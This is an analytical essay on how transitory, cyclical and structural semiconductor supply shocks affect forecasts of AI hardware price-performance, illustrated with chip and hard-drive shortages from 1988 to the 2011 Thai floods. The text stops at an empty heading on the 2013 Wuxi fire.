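# Transitory and structural supply shocks in forecasting AI hardware

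## Transitory, cyclical and structural shortages of chips

A chip shortage occurs when buyers want more semiconductors at the usual price than manufacturers can deliver. The industry has had several since the 1980s, often followed by gluts. Shortages matter to AI forecasters because what a developer can build depends heavily on how much computation its budget buys, and forecasters usually project that amount by extending a trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. When chips become scarce and expensive, forecasters have to decide whether that trend will resume where it left off, resume from a lower point, or continue at a slower pace.

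"Supply shock" here means a sudden gap between the chips buyers want at the usual price and the chips available, whether output fell or demand jumped while capacity stayed the same. A shock is *transitory* if price and availability return to their earlier trend well within the forecast horizon without new factories. A *cyclical* shortage ends when new capacity arrives or orders collapse, usually after one to three years and often in a glut. A *structural* shock changes the path of price, supply or the growth rate of either for the whole forecast horizon.

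### Why the label depends on the horizon

Whether a shortage is transitory or structural depends on the forecast horizon. A two-year shortage is structural in a forecast of next year's hardware prices, because prices won't return to trend within the forecast period. In a ten-year forecast, the same shortage is transitory in effect, even if ending it required new factories, because eight years of ordinary progress follow it. Five-year forecasts are the most sensitive to how long a shortage lasts, because a two-year shortage barely affects the result while a four-year shortage may still dominate it.

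By one estimate, the current shortage falls in this awkward range. The estimate comes from the headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says Manufacturing Bottlenecks Are a ‘2–3 Year Problem’* (2026). Huang, whose company is the largest seller of AI chips, has an incentive to tell investors that the shortage will pass, so his figure is weak evidence of how long it will last. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, was less sure. When an analyst asked on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call how long the boom could last, Wei said that demand for AI looked endless, but he answered "I do not know" on whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row (TSMC, 2026). On the same call, TSMC committed to spending $52–56 billion that year.

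The way chip companies use the word "structural" can mislead forecasters. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) refers several times to "structural" demand, meaning demand that the company expects to last. Lasting demand does not by itself cause a structural shock to prices. If factories catch up, prices can return to their old trend while sales stay far above theirs, so a price forecaster may correctly call the shock transitory while a quantity forecaster correctly calls it structural. Prices can also stay high after demand returns to normal if production costs rise permanently or suppliers leave the market.

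### Lost output and demand surges

A fire or flood at a factory removes existing output, so the loss cannot exceed what the plant was making. Engineers can inspect the damage and estimate a repair date. The plant still has its customers, designs and production recipes when the machines restart.

When demand surges against fixed capacity, chips can be scarce even when output is at a record. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, yet Wei told analysts that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers kept raising their requests while the company expanded, and Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow. Nvidia had described the same shortage in August, when, according to Manufacturing Dive, it had secured enough supply for 70% revenue growth in its next fiscal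 year but not enough to meet demand.

This kind of shortage has no repair date. Its end depends on how fast new capacity starts up and how large demand really is, both of which are hard to observe. Order books overstate demand when buyers try to secure a share of scarce supply by ordering more than they need, a practice called double ordering.

### From wafer to server

AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models, start as blank silicon wafers. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build circuits on each wafer layer by layer. This takes up to 1,400 process steps, according to EMSNow, a news site for electronics manufacturers. The wafer is then cut into logic dies, the bare processors.

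SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron separately make the memory, called HBM (high-bandwidth memory). It consists of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit, side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Leading AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. The finished unit goes onto a board and into a server, and the server goes into a rack with networking, cooling and power equipment.

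An accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output. If a chip takes *l* units of logic, *h* of memory and *c* of packaging, and suppliers can deliver *L*, *H* and *C*, the number of chips is the smallest of *L/l*, *H/h* and *C/c*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory as the tightest later in 2025, and predicts that advanced logic will become a more serious constraint over the next few years. A run of cyclical shortages in different components can therefore keep accelerators scarce for much longer than any one shortage lasts, which for buyers of finished chips begins to resemble a structural shock.

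The parts also differ in who else uses them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the remaining logic production. AI chip makers can therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding phone companies, but packaging and HBM have so few other buyers that increasing their supply requires more capacity.

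### How long new supply takes

Even when the necessary machines are idle and nothing delays production, a chip order takes roughly four to six months to become a product. A wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab on average, according to EMSNow, and 14 to 20 weeks at the upper end. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, adds four to eight weeks for final assembly and test. For AI chips, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about eight weeks before shipment.

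If the fabs are full, making more chips requires installing more machines. In a finished building, this takes well over a year, judging by TSMC's second fab in Arizona. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 and planned to move tools in that year. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, installation was then under way and production was due in the third quarter of 2027. That is at least a year and a half from finished building to first volume output, on a schedule TSMC had already brought forward. Packaging lines can grow faster. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, a four- to sixfold increase.

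In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Full output therefore comes three to five years after the decision to build. If the fab will use a manufacturing process that does not exist yet, the process must also be developed, and in July TSMC said the whole sequence takes five to seven years. Some announced schedules look shorter. In October the company added a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years away, but some of the preparation probably came before the announcement. The chips then need a data centre to run in, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build.

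Because of these lags, Wei said, TSMC expected the contribution to supply from its $52–56 billion budget for 2026 to be "almost none" that year and small in 2027. He hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. Until then, the company is relying on smaller measures: getting more wafers out of the same machines, converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, and moving jobs between production lines of different generations. Each converted tool leaves less capacity for customers who still want the older process.

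Chip supply can grow even if it hardly responds in the short term, because most of the growth in any given year follows from decisions that companies made two or more years before. TSMC's revenue is consistent with this. In April the company expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30%, in July by slightly above 40%, and by October by about 44%, 张 reports. None of the increase can have come from fabs that TSMC decided on in 2026. Some of it reflects earlier investment, some the small measures, and some a shift towards more expensive products, but revenue figures alone do not separate them.

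When fabs can't quickly raise output, a small gap between supply and demand can cause a large price rise. Suppose demand at the old price jumps by 30% and fabs can produce only 5% more chips. The price has to rise until buyers cut their intended purchases by about a fifth. If each 1% increase in price cuts purchases by 1%, the price has to rise by about 24%. If it cuts them by only 0.5%, which is plausible for buyers who are competing with one another, the price has to rise by more than 50%. If suppliers refuse to charge that much, customers have to wait for chips.

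The same lags explain why cyclical shortages so often end badly for producers. Companies base fabs that open in 2028 on demand forecasts made in 2026, and they cannot reverse the investment if demand falls short. Wei said on the January call that careless investment on this scale "will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

### Spot, contract, list and street prices

Chips have several prices at once, and these diverge in a shortage. The *spot price* is the price for immediate delivery on the open market. The *contract price* is what large buyers negotiate for a month, a quarter or longer. The *list price* is the maker's published or recommended price, and the *street price* is what shops and resellers actually charge. Spot and street prices can move within days. Contract prices change at the next negotiation, and a list price can stay the same through an entire shortage even though hardly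 anyone can buy at it. A doubling of spot prices reflects conditions in the small part of supply that was not already under contract.

The problem is worse for AI accelerators, because most have no single list price. Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. It prices Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It gives nearly every other chip one price throughout, so the series misses later price cuts and spot prices, and a temporary shortage could barely show up in it. It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, so these chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

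Average prices can also mislead because they reflect changes in the mix of products sold. On TSMC's January call, an analyst estimated that the company's average wafer price had risen by around 20% for a second year. Part of that rise came from a shift towards more advanced and expensive wafers, and Wendell Huang, the finance chief, replied that price increases in recent years had only covered inflation in costs.

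A longer lead time, the wait between order and delivery, raises the effective price of chips even if the list price stays the same. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, a buyer who pays today's price and receives the chips six months later has in effect paid 18% above the trend price at the time of delivery.

### A five-year example

Suppose price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, improves by 40% a year. This is a round number near the lower end of Epoch AI's range for recent growth, 36% to 66% with 90% confidence. After *t* years, a dollar buys 1.4^*t* times as much as at the start, divided by the ratio of the actual price to the trend price. Now suppose prices double overnight. They may stay at twice the trend, or the excess may halve every year, so that buyers pay 100% over trend at first, 50% after one year and 25% after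 two. The last row of the table shows a different shock, in which annual improvement drops from 40% to 30% without a jump in prices.

| What a dollar buys, relative to the day before the shock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1.40 | 1.96 | 5.4 | 28.9 |
| Price doubles, excess halves every year | 0.93 | 1.57 | 5.2 | 28.9 |
| Price doubles for good | 0.70 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
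| Growth falls to 30% a year | 1.30 | 1.69 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

A permanent doubling of the price is a *level shift*. It halves the five-year gain from 5.4-fold to 2.7-fold, and it also halves the ten-year gain. Every milestone on the old trend arrives ln 2 / ln 1.4, or about two, years late, and the delay never grows. If the excess fades, the five-year gain is still 5.2-fold, or 5.3-fold if it fades in logarithms, as statistical models usually assume. The halving rate is an assumption here, and in practice a forecaster would estimate it from past shocks and revise it as new prices came in. After one year, though, both doublings leave the buyer worse off than before the shock, and a single reading of 0.93 or 0.70 would not be enough to tell which one was under way.

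A *change in growth rate* has little effect at first, but its effect exceeds that of the permanent doubling after a little more than nine years. It is also the hardest to notice in time. After one year, the difference between 1.30 and 1.40 is too small to see in data as uneven as the real series. Epoch AI found that series growing by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A flat year between two generations can be mistaken for a shock. The trend itself is also uncertain. Growth of 36% a year gives a 4.7-fold gain over five years and growth of 66% gives a 12.6-fold gain, a wider spread than a permanent doubling of prices would cause.

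The answer also depends on what is being forecast. If a company spends the same sum once a year, starting on the day of the shock, then after five purchases it has 17% less total computing power than it would have had without the shock under the fading excess, even though prices are almost back on trend by then, and 50% less under the permanent doubling. When the number of chips is fixed, a higher price affects who gets them but not the world's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a period that included shortages of both packaging and memory.

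## Chip shortages and gluts from 1986 to 2001

Memory chips have the best early record of how shortages begin and end. DRAM is a standard product, so buyers can switch suppliers, and its price moves quickly when supply is tight. In normal years the price falls by 25–30%, according to an October 1996 Christian Science Monitor article, *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop*. A shortage can therefore show up as a flat price, because a DRAM price that doesn't change for a year ends up 33–43% above where its usual decline would have put it.

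### The DRAM shortage of 1988

The shortage grew out of a glut. When 64-kilobit (64K) chips ran short in 1984, manufacturers built fabs (Garfinkel, 1988, *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs*). Computer sales then weakened. The advertised price of a 256K chip fell from $8.95 in January 1985 to $2.95 by September (Smith, 2016, *Out Of Memory Error*). By the end of that year, five of the seven US companies that sold high-capacity DRAM had left the business, leaving only Texas Instruments and Micron.

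The American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling below cost, and in September 1986 the two governments agreed on minimum prices for Japanese exports. Irwin (1996) writes in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that Japan's trade ministry, MITI, did not control prices directly, so it pressed manufacturers to produce less. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), many manufacturers also began preparing in autumn 1987 to switch from 256K to 1-megabit chips. The new chips were much harder to make, and Smith reports that much of the converted capacity stood idle. Computer makers, whose sales were growing again, could get fewer of the old chips and not enough of the new ones.

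The DRAM shortfall was fairly small, but prices rose sharply. Industry sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chip Shortage Slows Kaypro Output* expected manufacturers to sell 1.2 billion DRAM chips in 1988 and thought buyers would have taken another 250 million, a shortfall of about a sixth. Flamm's *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (1993) found that the retail spot price of a 256K chip quadrupled between early 1987 and early 1988, while US contract prices rose by 60%. It cites an estimate that manufacturers sold about 70% of DRAM directly to large users under contract, with the rest split equally between authorised distributors and the open market. If the distributors charged contract prices, the average price roughly doubled, and a forecaster who watched only the spot market would have estimated an increase about three times too large.

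The timing is less certain. In the series Smith uses, the price of the 256K chip rose about as much as in Flamm's data but months later, from $2.95 at the start of 1988 to $12.45 by July. Flamm's series is probably the better guide, because he used dated weekly prices and confirmed with the seller that the chips were in stock. Neither series accounts for chips that buyers could not get at all. Hewlett-Packard postponed a new computer for lack of DRAM, and suppliers cut or cancelled deliveries to some buyers with contracts.

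People disagreed at the time about how much the trade agreement was to blame for the shortage. A 1988 defence of the agreement in Tech Monitor, a technology news service, pointed out that market prices were already well above the minimum, so abolishing the minimum would not increase supply. This is a good argument about price floors in 1988, but it doesn't address the production that MITI had discouraged earlier or the American capacity that had closed before the agreement. MITI denied limiting production, but Irwin, writing several years later, treats the cuts as fact.

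In September 1988, forecasts of when the chip shortage would end differed by up to a year. Some analysts expected relief by the end of 1988, whereas Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, expected the shortage to last well into 1989 and perhaps into the third quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Chairman Expects Chip Shortage to Continue* (1988). Garfinkel also expected no relief before mid-1989, because few companies wanted to make more 256K chips and the 1-megabit lines were still producing too few usable chips. In December, Dataquest (1988), a market research firm, reported that 256K chips were still in short supply. By the following March, lead times were falling and Dataquest (1989) warned that supply might overshoot demand. Prices stayed high until June 1989 in Smith's data, which matched the later forecasts.

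The shortage ended as 1-megabit chips took over the market. High prices had also led South Korean manufacturers, which the agreement did not cover, to enter sooner. The shortage lasted a little over two years, from the first price increases to the fall in prices in mid-1989, which is typical of a cyclical shortage. The change in suppliers lasted much longer. American companies that had left DRAM did not return, and a consortium meant to bring production back to the United States never got started.

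Long-run averages can show that prices resumed falling at their old rate, but they are nearly useless for detecting whether prices returned to their old path. According to Smith, a megabyte cost $133 at its cheapest in October 1987 and about a third of a cent in November 2016. That is an average decline of 30% a year, in line with the normal rate. But even a permanent doubling of the price would have changed the average over those 29 years by less than two percentage points.

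### The resin plant explosion of 1993

On 4 July 1993, contaminated solvent exploded at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, killing one person and injuring three (Wakakura and Tamura, *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum*). The plant made an epoxy resin used in the black plastic packages that protect most chips. According to news reports, it produced 60% of the world's supply of the resin.

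Spot prices for memory rose long before anyone ran out of resin. Tech Monitor reported that one-megabyte modules went from $33 to between $65 and $72 in about a week. By 6 August the average spot price was $89 per megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier, according to the Chicago Tribune article *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic*. Large computer makers were paying $55 on the spot market, up from $37 in May, but they bought most of their memory under contract. A Dataquest analyst expected the price increase to cost them only about $30 per computer, and small manufacturers $100 to $150.

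The figures that Dataquest (1993) published on 19 July were enough to work out whether a real shortage was coming. Sumitomo had been making 7,500 of the 16,300 tonnes of resin that Japan produced each year, or 46%. The other four Japanese manufacturers had only 1,200 tonnes of unused capacity between them. North American users had enough stock for eight to ten weeks. If other users held similar stocks, everyone shared them, and nobody replaced any of the lost output, the stocks would have covered a 46% gap for 17 to 22 weeks, until some time between the start of November and early December. If the plant's true share was 60%, they would have run out about a month earlier.

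Forecasts at the time were close to this. Dataquest expected no effect on the industry for another four to six months. Hitachi expected to run out of stock after October. Tech Monitor cited an analyst at Baring Securities who thought there might be a shortage from early November to January, assuming Sumitomo restarted in December. Earlier reports had put the restart at least six months away.

Sumitomo did better than that. One of its two production lines had suffered little damage and was making resin again by November. Tech Monitor reported that the company had also arranged to get more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers. That is about three times the spare capacity in Dataquest's table, so either the table's figure was too low or the producers diverted some resin from other customers. The US industry association announced that the restart had averted the shortage,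 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Some production was probably still lost. Trio-Tech, a chip-testing company, blamed a 5% fall in quarterly revenue on customers who couldn't get epoxy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech’s Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage*. However, companies have an incentive to blame outside causes for a weak quarter.

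Even so, memory did not become cheap again. Demand for personal computers was booming, and most new machines came with 4 megabytes of memory, about twice as much as a year before. The president of a company that sold memory upgrades told the Chicago Tribune that the market had been overheated for some time and that shortages were inevitable with or without the explosion. StorageNewsletter, which gets the year of the explosion wrong, also later wrote that the accident set off a shortage that was already developing. Forecasters who called the explosion a transitory shock were right about resin, but any who concluded that memory prices would soon return to trend were wrong for more than two years.

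### The memory boom and the collapse of 1996

The world chip market grew by about 30% a year from 1993 to 1996 as people bought computers to run Windows, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Memory prices barely changed between 1993 and 1995, and after three years without their usual decline, they were between 2.4 and 2.9 times as high as the old trend implied. These shortage prices gave DRAM makers a strong incentive to add capacity.

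By autumn 1996, prices had fallen 80%. Tech Monitor reported that in November large buyers in Japan paid between $8.36 and $9.25 for a 16-megabit chip, about a fifth of what they had paid a year earlier. Most of this fall was a delayed return to the pre-1993 trend. If the price had fallen by 25–30% in each of the four years, it would have ended up 68–76% lower, so the actual price was 17–37% below trend. A forecaster who kept extrapolating that trend through the boom would have been badly wrong in 1995 but roughly right by the end of 1996.

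Forecasters underestimated the speed of the collapse. In the spring of 1996, Dataquest's surveys of chip buyers found orders and lead times falling while inventories rose, but the firm still forecast "gradually lower prices" in the headline of its third-quarter price survey. When prices rebounded to $12–14 that autumn, few analysts expected the recovery to last, and it was over by November. International Data Corporation, another research firm, predicted that the glut in 16-megabit chips would not peak until the second quarter of 1997.

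The glut lasted longer than that forecast suggested. Early in 1997, spot prices jumped again as Korean manufacturers cut production, and Tech Monitor discussed whether the shortages of the 1980s were about to return, but they did not. A year later, Dataquest (1998) described a large oversupply in 1997 and found that capacity still clearly exceeded demand. It expected the market to approach balance around the end of 1998, provided manufacturers limited new investment. By that estimate, the glut would last almost three years, about as long as the boom that had caused it.

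Slow construction explains much of this pattern, although a new fab then took only one to two years to build, according to Flamm's symposium remarks in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Companies also could not smooth out the cycle by stockpiling chips, because chips lose value quickly. Used fabs sold for little, so their owners had a reason to keep producing even when chip prices were low.

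### The Taiwan earthquake of 1999

The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 21 September 1999 cut power to the island's main cluster of fabs in Hsinchu, far from the epicentre. The fabs lost wafers in production, but their buildings survived, and most were running again within weeks.

Buyers rushed to secure memory, and spot prices peaked in September at around $25 a chip, according to figures in The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999). The price was close to $20 in the first week of October and later that month fell as low as about $10, 60% below the peak. Within six weeks, those who had bought because they expected a shortage held stock worth less than half of what they had paid.

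In both accidents, the lost output could be estimated, the factories were repairable, and existing stocks covered at least part of the gap. Spot prices doubled in 1993 because buyers expected a shortage, though few had actually run short. New capacity played almost no role. Dow Chemical could have spent $3–5 million to restart the resin plant it had closed in 1991, but it did not want to reopen the plant for a few months of high prices. It wanted Sumitomo to commit to buying five years of output, which Sumitomo was reluctant to do.

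The shortages of 1988 and 1993–95 lasted long enough for companies to expand. Prices stayed high for years, and the second shortage also caused the glut that ended it. A forecaster could not have identified which kind of shortage was under way from the size of the first price jump. The spot price more than doubled in four weeks in 1993, a faster rise than in 1987. Two accidents are also a small sample, and the repairs went well in both. If Sumitomo had needed a year to rebuild, stocks would have run out and somebody would probably have taken Dow's offer.

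### The boom of 2000 and the bust of 2001

The internet and mobile phones drove the next boom. Flamm told the National Research Council symposium that fabs near the technological frontier typically ran at 90–97% of capacity from 1997 until the downturn in 2001. Older fabs had ample spare capacity, which had made capacity look sufficient in industry-wide averages.

Memory prices fell first. In autumn 2000 the spot price of a 64-megabit chip dropped below $6 while DRAM makers were still talking about strong demand, according to IT World Canada's *Spot price for 64M-bit DRAM chips sinks below US$6*. An executive at Elpida, a Japanese manufacturer, predicted that prices would rise in October or November. In November 2001, large buyers were paying a contract price of $1.45 for a standard 128-megabit chip, Neowin's *Buyers enjoy fire sale in 256Mbit DRAMs* reports. That is about 88% less per bit,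 although the comparison mixes spot and contract prices. By June 2002 the contract price had more than tripled to $4.57, so it would have been an equally big mistake to extrapolate from the boom or from the bottom of the glut.

The bust spread well beyond memory chips. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, although most forecasters had predicted growth. Utilisation of the 8-inch wafer lines that had been the most advanced in 1997 dropped to 70–80%. But fabs using the newest processes stayed as full as they could be, because they made the best chips at the lowest cost. The industry as a whole can therefore have a glut while its most advanced products are in short supply.

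### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

Cisco, the largest maker of internet networking equipment, became the best-known casualty of the bust. During the boom its customers waited months for equipment, and many ordered more than they needed or placed the same order with several suppliers. Cisco was itself short of components and committed to buying large quantities in advance. When demand collapsed, its sales fell 30% in one quarter, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001. It took a charge of about $2.25 billion, nearly half of that quarter's sales, for inventory it no longer expected to use. Duplicate orders explain only part of the collapse. Many of Cisco's customers were young telecommunications companies that had run out of money, so much of the lost demand had been real when they ordered.

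Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang had explained the mechanism four years earlier in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), the standard paper on the bullwhip effect. This is the tendency of orders to swing more widely than final sales, and increasingly so further up the supply chain. They identified four causes. Companies forecast demand from the orders they receive, so each adds its own safety margin to a change its customer has already exaggerated. They also place orders in batches instead of continuously, and stock up when prices are temporarily low. Finally, when a supplier rations a scarce product in proportion to orders, customers ask for more than they want.

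Buyers can rationally order more chips than they need during a shortage. Suppose ten buyers need 100 chips each, and the supplier has only 500, which it divides in proportion to orders. If every buyer orders 100, each gets 50. A buyer who orders 200 while the others order 100 gets about 91, so every buyer has a reason to inflate its order. If all ten order 200, each still gets 50, but the supplier now has orders for 2,000 chips when buyers need only 1,000. If it builds enough capacity to fill those orders, half of that capacity will have no customers.

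Longer lead times inflate orders even when buyers are honest. A manufacturer that uses 100 chips a week and waits ten weeks for delivery must always have 1,000 chips on order. If the wait grows to twenty weeks, the manufacturer needs 2,000 on order. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the lead time lengthens by one week every week for ten weeks, stays at twenty weeks for a while, and then shortens at the same speed.

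| Phase | Lead time | Chips used per week | Chips ordered per week | On order at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 weeks | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Waits lengthen | 10 to 20 weeks | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Waits stay long | 20 weeks | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Waits shorten | 20 to 10 weeks | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| After the shortage | 10 weeks | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The manufacturer never uses more than 100 chips a week, but its orders to the supplier double for ten weeks, return to normal, and then stop for another ten weeks. It orders the extra 1,000 chips only because the wait is longer, and the extra demand disappears when the wait shortens. Rising orders also lead to more orders, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill quotes longer lead times, which make its customers order further ahead.

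In this example, a forecaster can recover the true rate of use by dividing the chips on order by the lead time, since 2,000 chips over twenty weeks is still 100 a week. The correction fails if buyers also place duplicate orders. A manufacturer that places its full order with each of two suppliers has 4,000 chips on order at a twenty-week lead time, so it appears to use 200 a week. Neither supplier can tell that half of the total will be cancelled, because each sees only its own order for 2,000 chips, all of which the customer seems to need.

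## Floods, fires and the memory boom, 2011 to 2019

Between 2011 and 2013, three disasters stopped a large part of the world's output of silicon wafers, hard drives and DRAM respectively. The factories recovered within a year in all three cases, but some prices never returned to their old path, most clearly those of hard drives.

### The Tohoku earthquake of 2011

The earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 stopped two plants that made 25% of the world's silicon wafers, according to an estimate by the research firm iSuppli cited in Cuya's *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* (2011). Memory prices jumped as analysts warned of shortages, but the fears soon faded. Wafer makers were back at full capacity by July, and large stocks covered the gap, according to The Register's *Tech titans say sayonara to Japan in quake wake* (2012). Losing a quarter of world output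 for four months equals losing one month's total output, and the loss is smaller if the plants restart gradually.

Car makers suffered more, because they could not replace the chips they lost. A Renesas plant at Naka made about 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines and brakes. Toyota bought its control systems from several suppliers to spread the risk, but all of them used the same chips from that plant, as Matsuo (2015) explains in *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota’s coordination mechanism*. Switching to another company's chip would have required new software, and customers had to certify any new production line.

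Both companies recovered sooner than they had forecast. Ten days after the earthquake, Renesas expected to restart mass production on 1 September. With up to 2,500 outside workers a day helping with repairs, it restarted on 1 June. Because these chips take two months to make, the first shipments followed in August. In April, Toyota expected production to return to normal in November or December. Its Japanese output was 78% lower than a year earlier in April, 16% lower in June and 12% higher in August.

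Renesas may have lost customers as well as a few months of output. While it could not deliver, it had to recommend competitors to its customers, and an iSuppli analyst told The Register that some might not come back. Its sales fell by 10.5% in 2011 while world chip revenue rose slightly, although a strong yen also contributed to the fall.

### Hard drives after the Thai floods

Forecasters had extrapolated hard drive prices in much the same way as chip prices. Rosenthal (2017) recalls in *patting myself on back* that in early 2011 it was common to treat a 30–40% annual fall in the cost of a gigabyte as a law of nature. That October, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, according to Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage*.

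Western Digital, one of the two largest hard drive manufacturers, stopped all its Thai production in the week of 10 October. One building was under six feet of water until power returned on 26 November, and production restarted there four days later, according to The Register's *WD dries out flood-trashed fab, pumps out first disks* (2011), but the company's annual report puts the restart in the following quarter. Western Digital shipped 28.5 million drives in the last quarter of 2011, down from 52.2 million a year earlier, TWICE reported.

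Across the industry, shipments fell 29% that quarter and the average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66, according to iSuppli figures in CDRinfo's *Hard Disk Drive Prices Not Expected to Return to Pre-Flood Levels* (2012). Retail prices rose much more. CDRinfo reported that one 2-terabyte drive went from $70 to $245 in less than a month and had fallen to $163 by December.

Forecasts of the recovery differed by almost a year. In November 2011, industry sources expected an "obvious improvement" by January, according to TechSpot's *Seagate*. Steve Luczo, the chief executive of Seagate, the other large manufacturer, expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2012, according to The Register's *Seagate's Luczo* (2011). Kobie's *Seagate* (2011) reported that the company expected the industry to supply 120 million drives in the next quarter against demand of about 180 million. The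 industry shipped 145 million in the first quarter of 2012, and by the summer Western Digital believed it could meet the demand it expected. Output recovered in about nine months, later than the industry sources had expected but sooner than Luczo had predicted. Luczo had a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since large customers were paying in advance to secure drives.

Prices took much longer to come down. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not pay that little again until September 2013. According to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*, industry pundits had predicted a recovery in three months to a year, and nobody had guessed two years. In June 2012, however, iSuppli forecast that the average price of a drive would not return to its pre-flood level until 2014. Even that may have been optimistic. Western Digital's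 average price per drive was still $60 in its 2015 fiscal year, compared with $45 in the year before the floods, partly because it was selling more expensive kinds of drive.

iSuppli said this was partly because computer makers, afraid of running short again, had signed long-term contracts at prices about 20% above pre-flood levels. Mergers had also raised the market share of the two largest manufacturers from 62% to 85%, giving them more power over prices. *HDD industry seeks to reset pricing* (De Maesschalck, 2012) reported that an IDC analyst had made a similar point in April, saying that the industry had hit the "reset" button.

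By September 2013, Backblaze was paying the same price as before the floods, but this was far above the earlier trend. Its average cost had fallen by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26% a year, according to a later Backblaze post. The table compares what the company paid with what it would have paid if prices had kept falling at that rate from September 2011. The last price in the table comes from Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

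| Date | Price paid (cents per gigabyte) | Price on the 26% trend | Ratio of actual price to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| September 2013 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| January 2015 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| January 2017 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| November 2022 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 9 |

The ratio was still growing eleven years later, rather than returning to 1 or settling at a higher level. The growth rate had therefore changed, and the floods cannot have been the main reason.

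Higher profit margins explain only a small part of the gap. Western Digital's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 18.8% in the fiscal year before the floods to 29.2% in the next, and stayed at 28–29% through 2015. If production costs had stayed the same, this would have raised prices by about 14%. That figure overstates the lasting change, because aggressive pricing had squeezed margins in the year before the floods. Measured from the 24.4% margin of fiscal 2010, the price increase is about 6%.

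Slower technical progress probably explains most of the rest. Rosenthal and colleagues reported that the industry had planned to fit 40% more data on the same disk area each year, but by 2012 its roadmap showed no more than 20%. Its next recording technology, which heats the disk with a laser to write smaller bits, was due by early 2010 but had not arrived. Weaker competition could also have slowed progress, but the evidence is mixed. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) found in *Mergers and Innovation* that after the mergers Seagate spent more on research, launched more products and reduced the cost of storage to users, while the results for Western Digital were inconsistent.

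The slowdown may have started before the floods. Rosenthal dates it to 2010, based on disk prices that Preeti Gupta of UC Santa Cruz reviewed in 2014. Backblaze's purchases don't show it as clearly, because the company's cost fell from about 6 cents to 4.4 cents in the first nine months of 2011. The price war probably caused some of that drop. Either way, a forecaster could have found two warnings before October 2011, the delay in the new recording technology and the mergers that the manufacturers had announced in March and April.

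Rosenthal and Gupta estimated that storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the old trend. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. Backblaze's price in January 2015 was 4.9 times what it would have been had it fallen 40% a year from January 2011, but only 2.1 times what it would have been had it fallen 26% a year. Rosenthal and Gupta's projections of future prices did better. They compared annual declines of 10% and 20%, and Backblaze's price roughly halved between 2013 and 2017, a fall of about 16% a year.

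### The Wuxi fire of 2013

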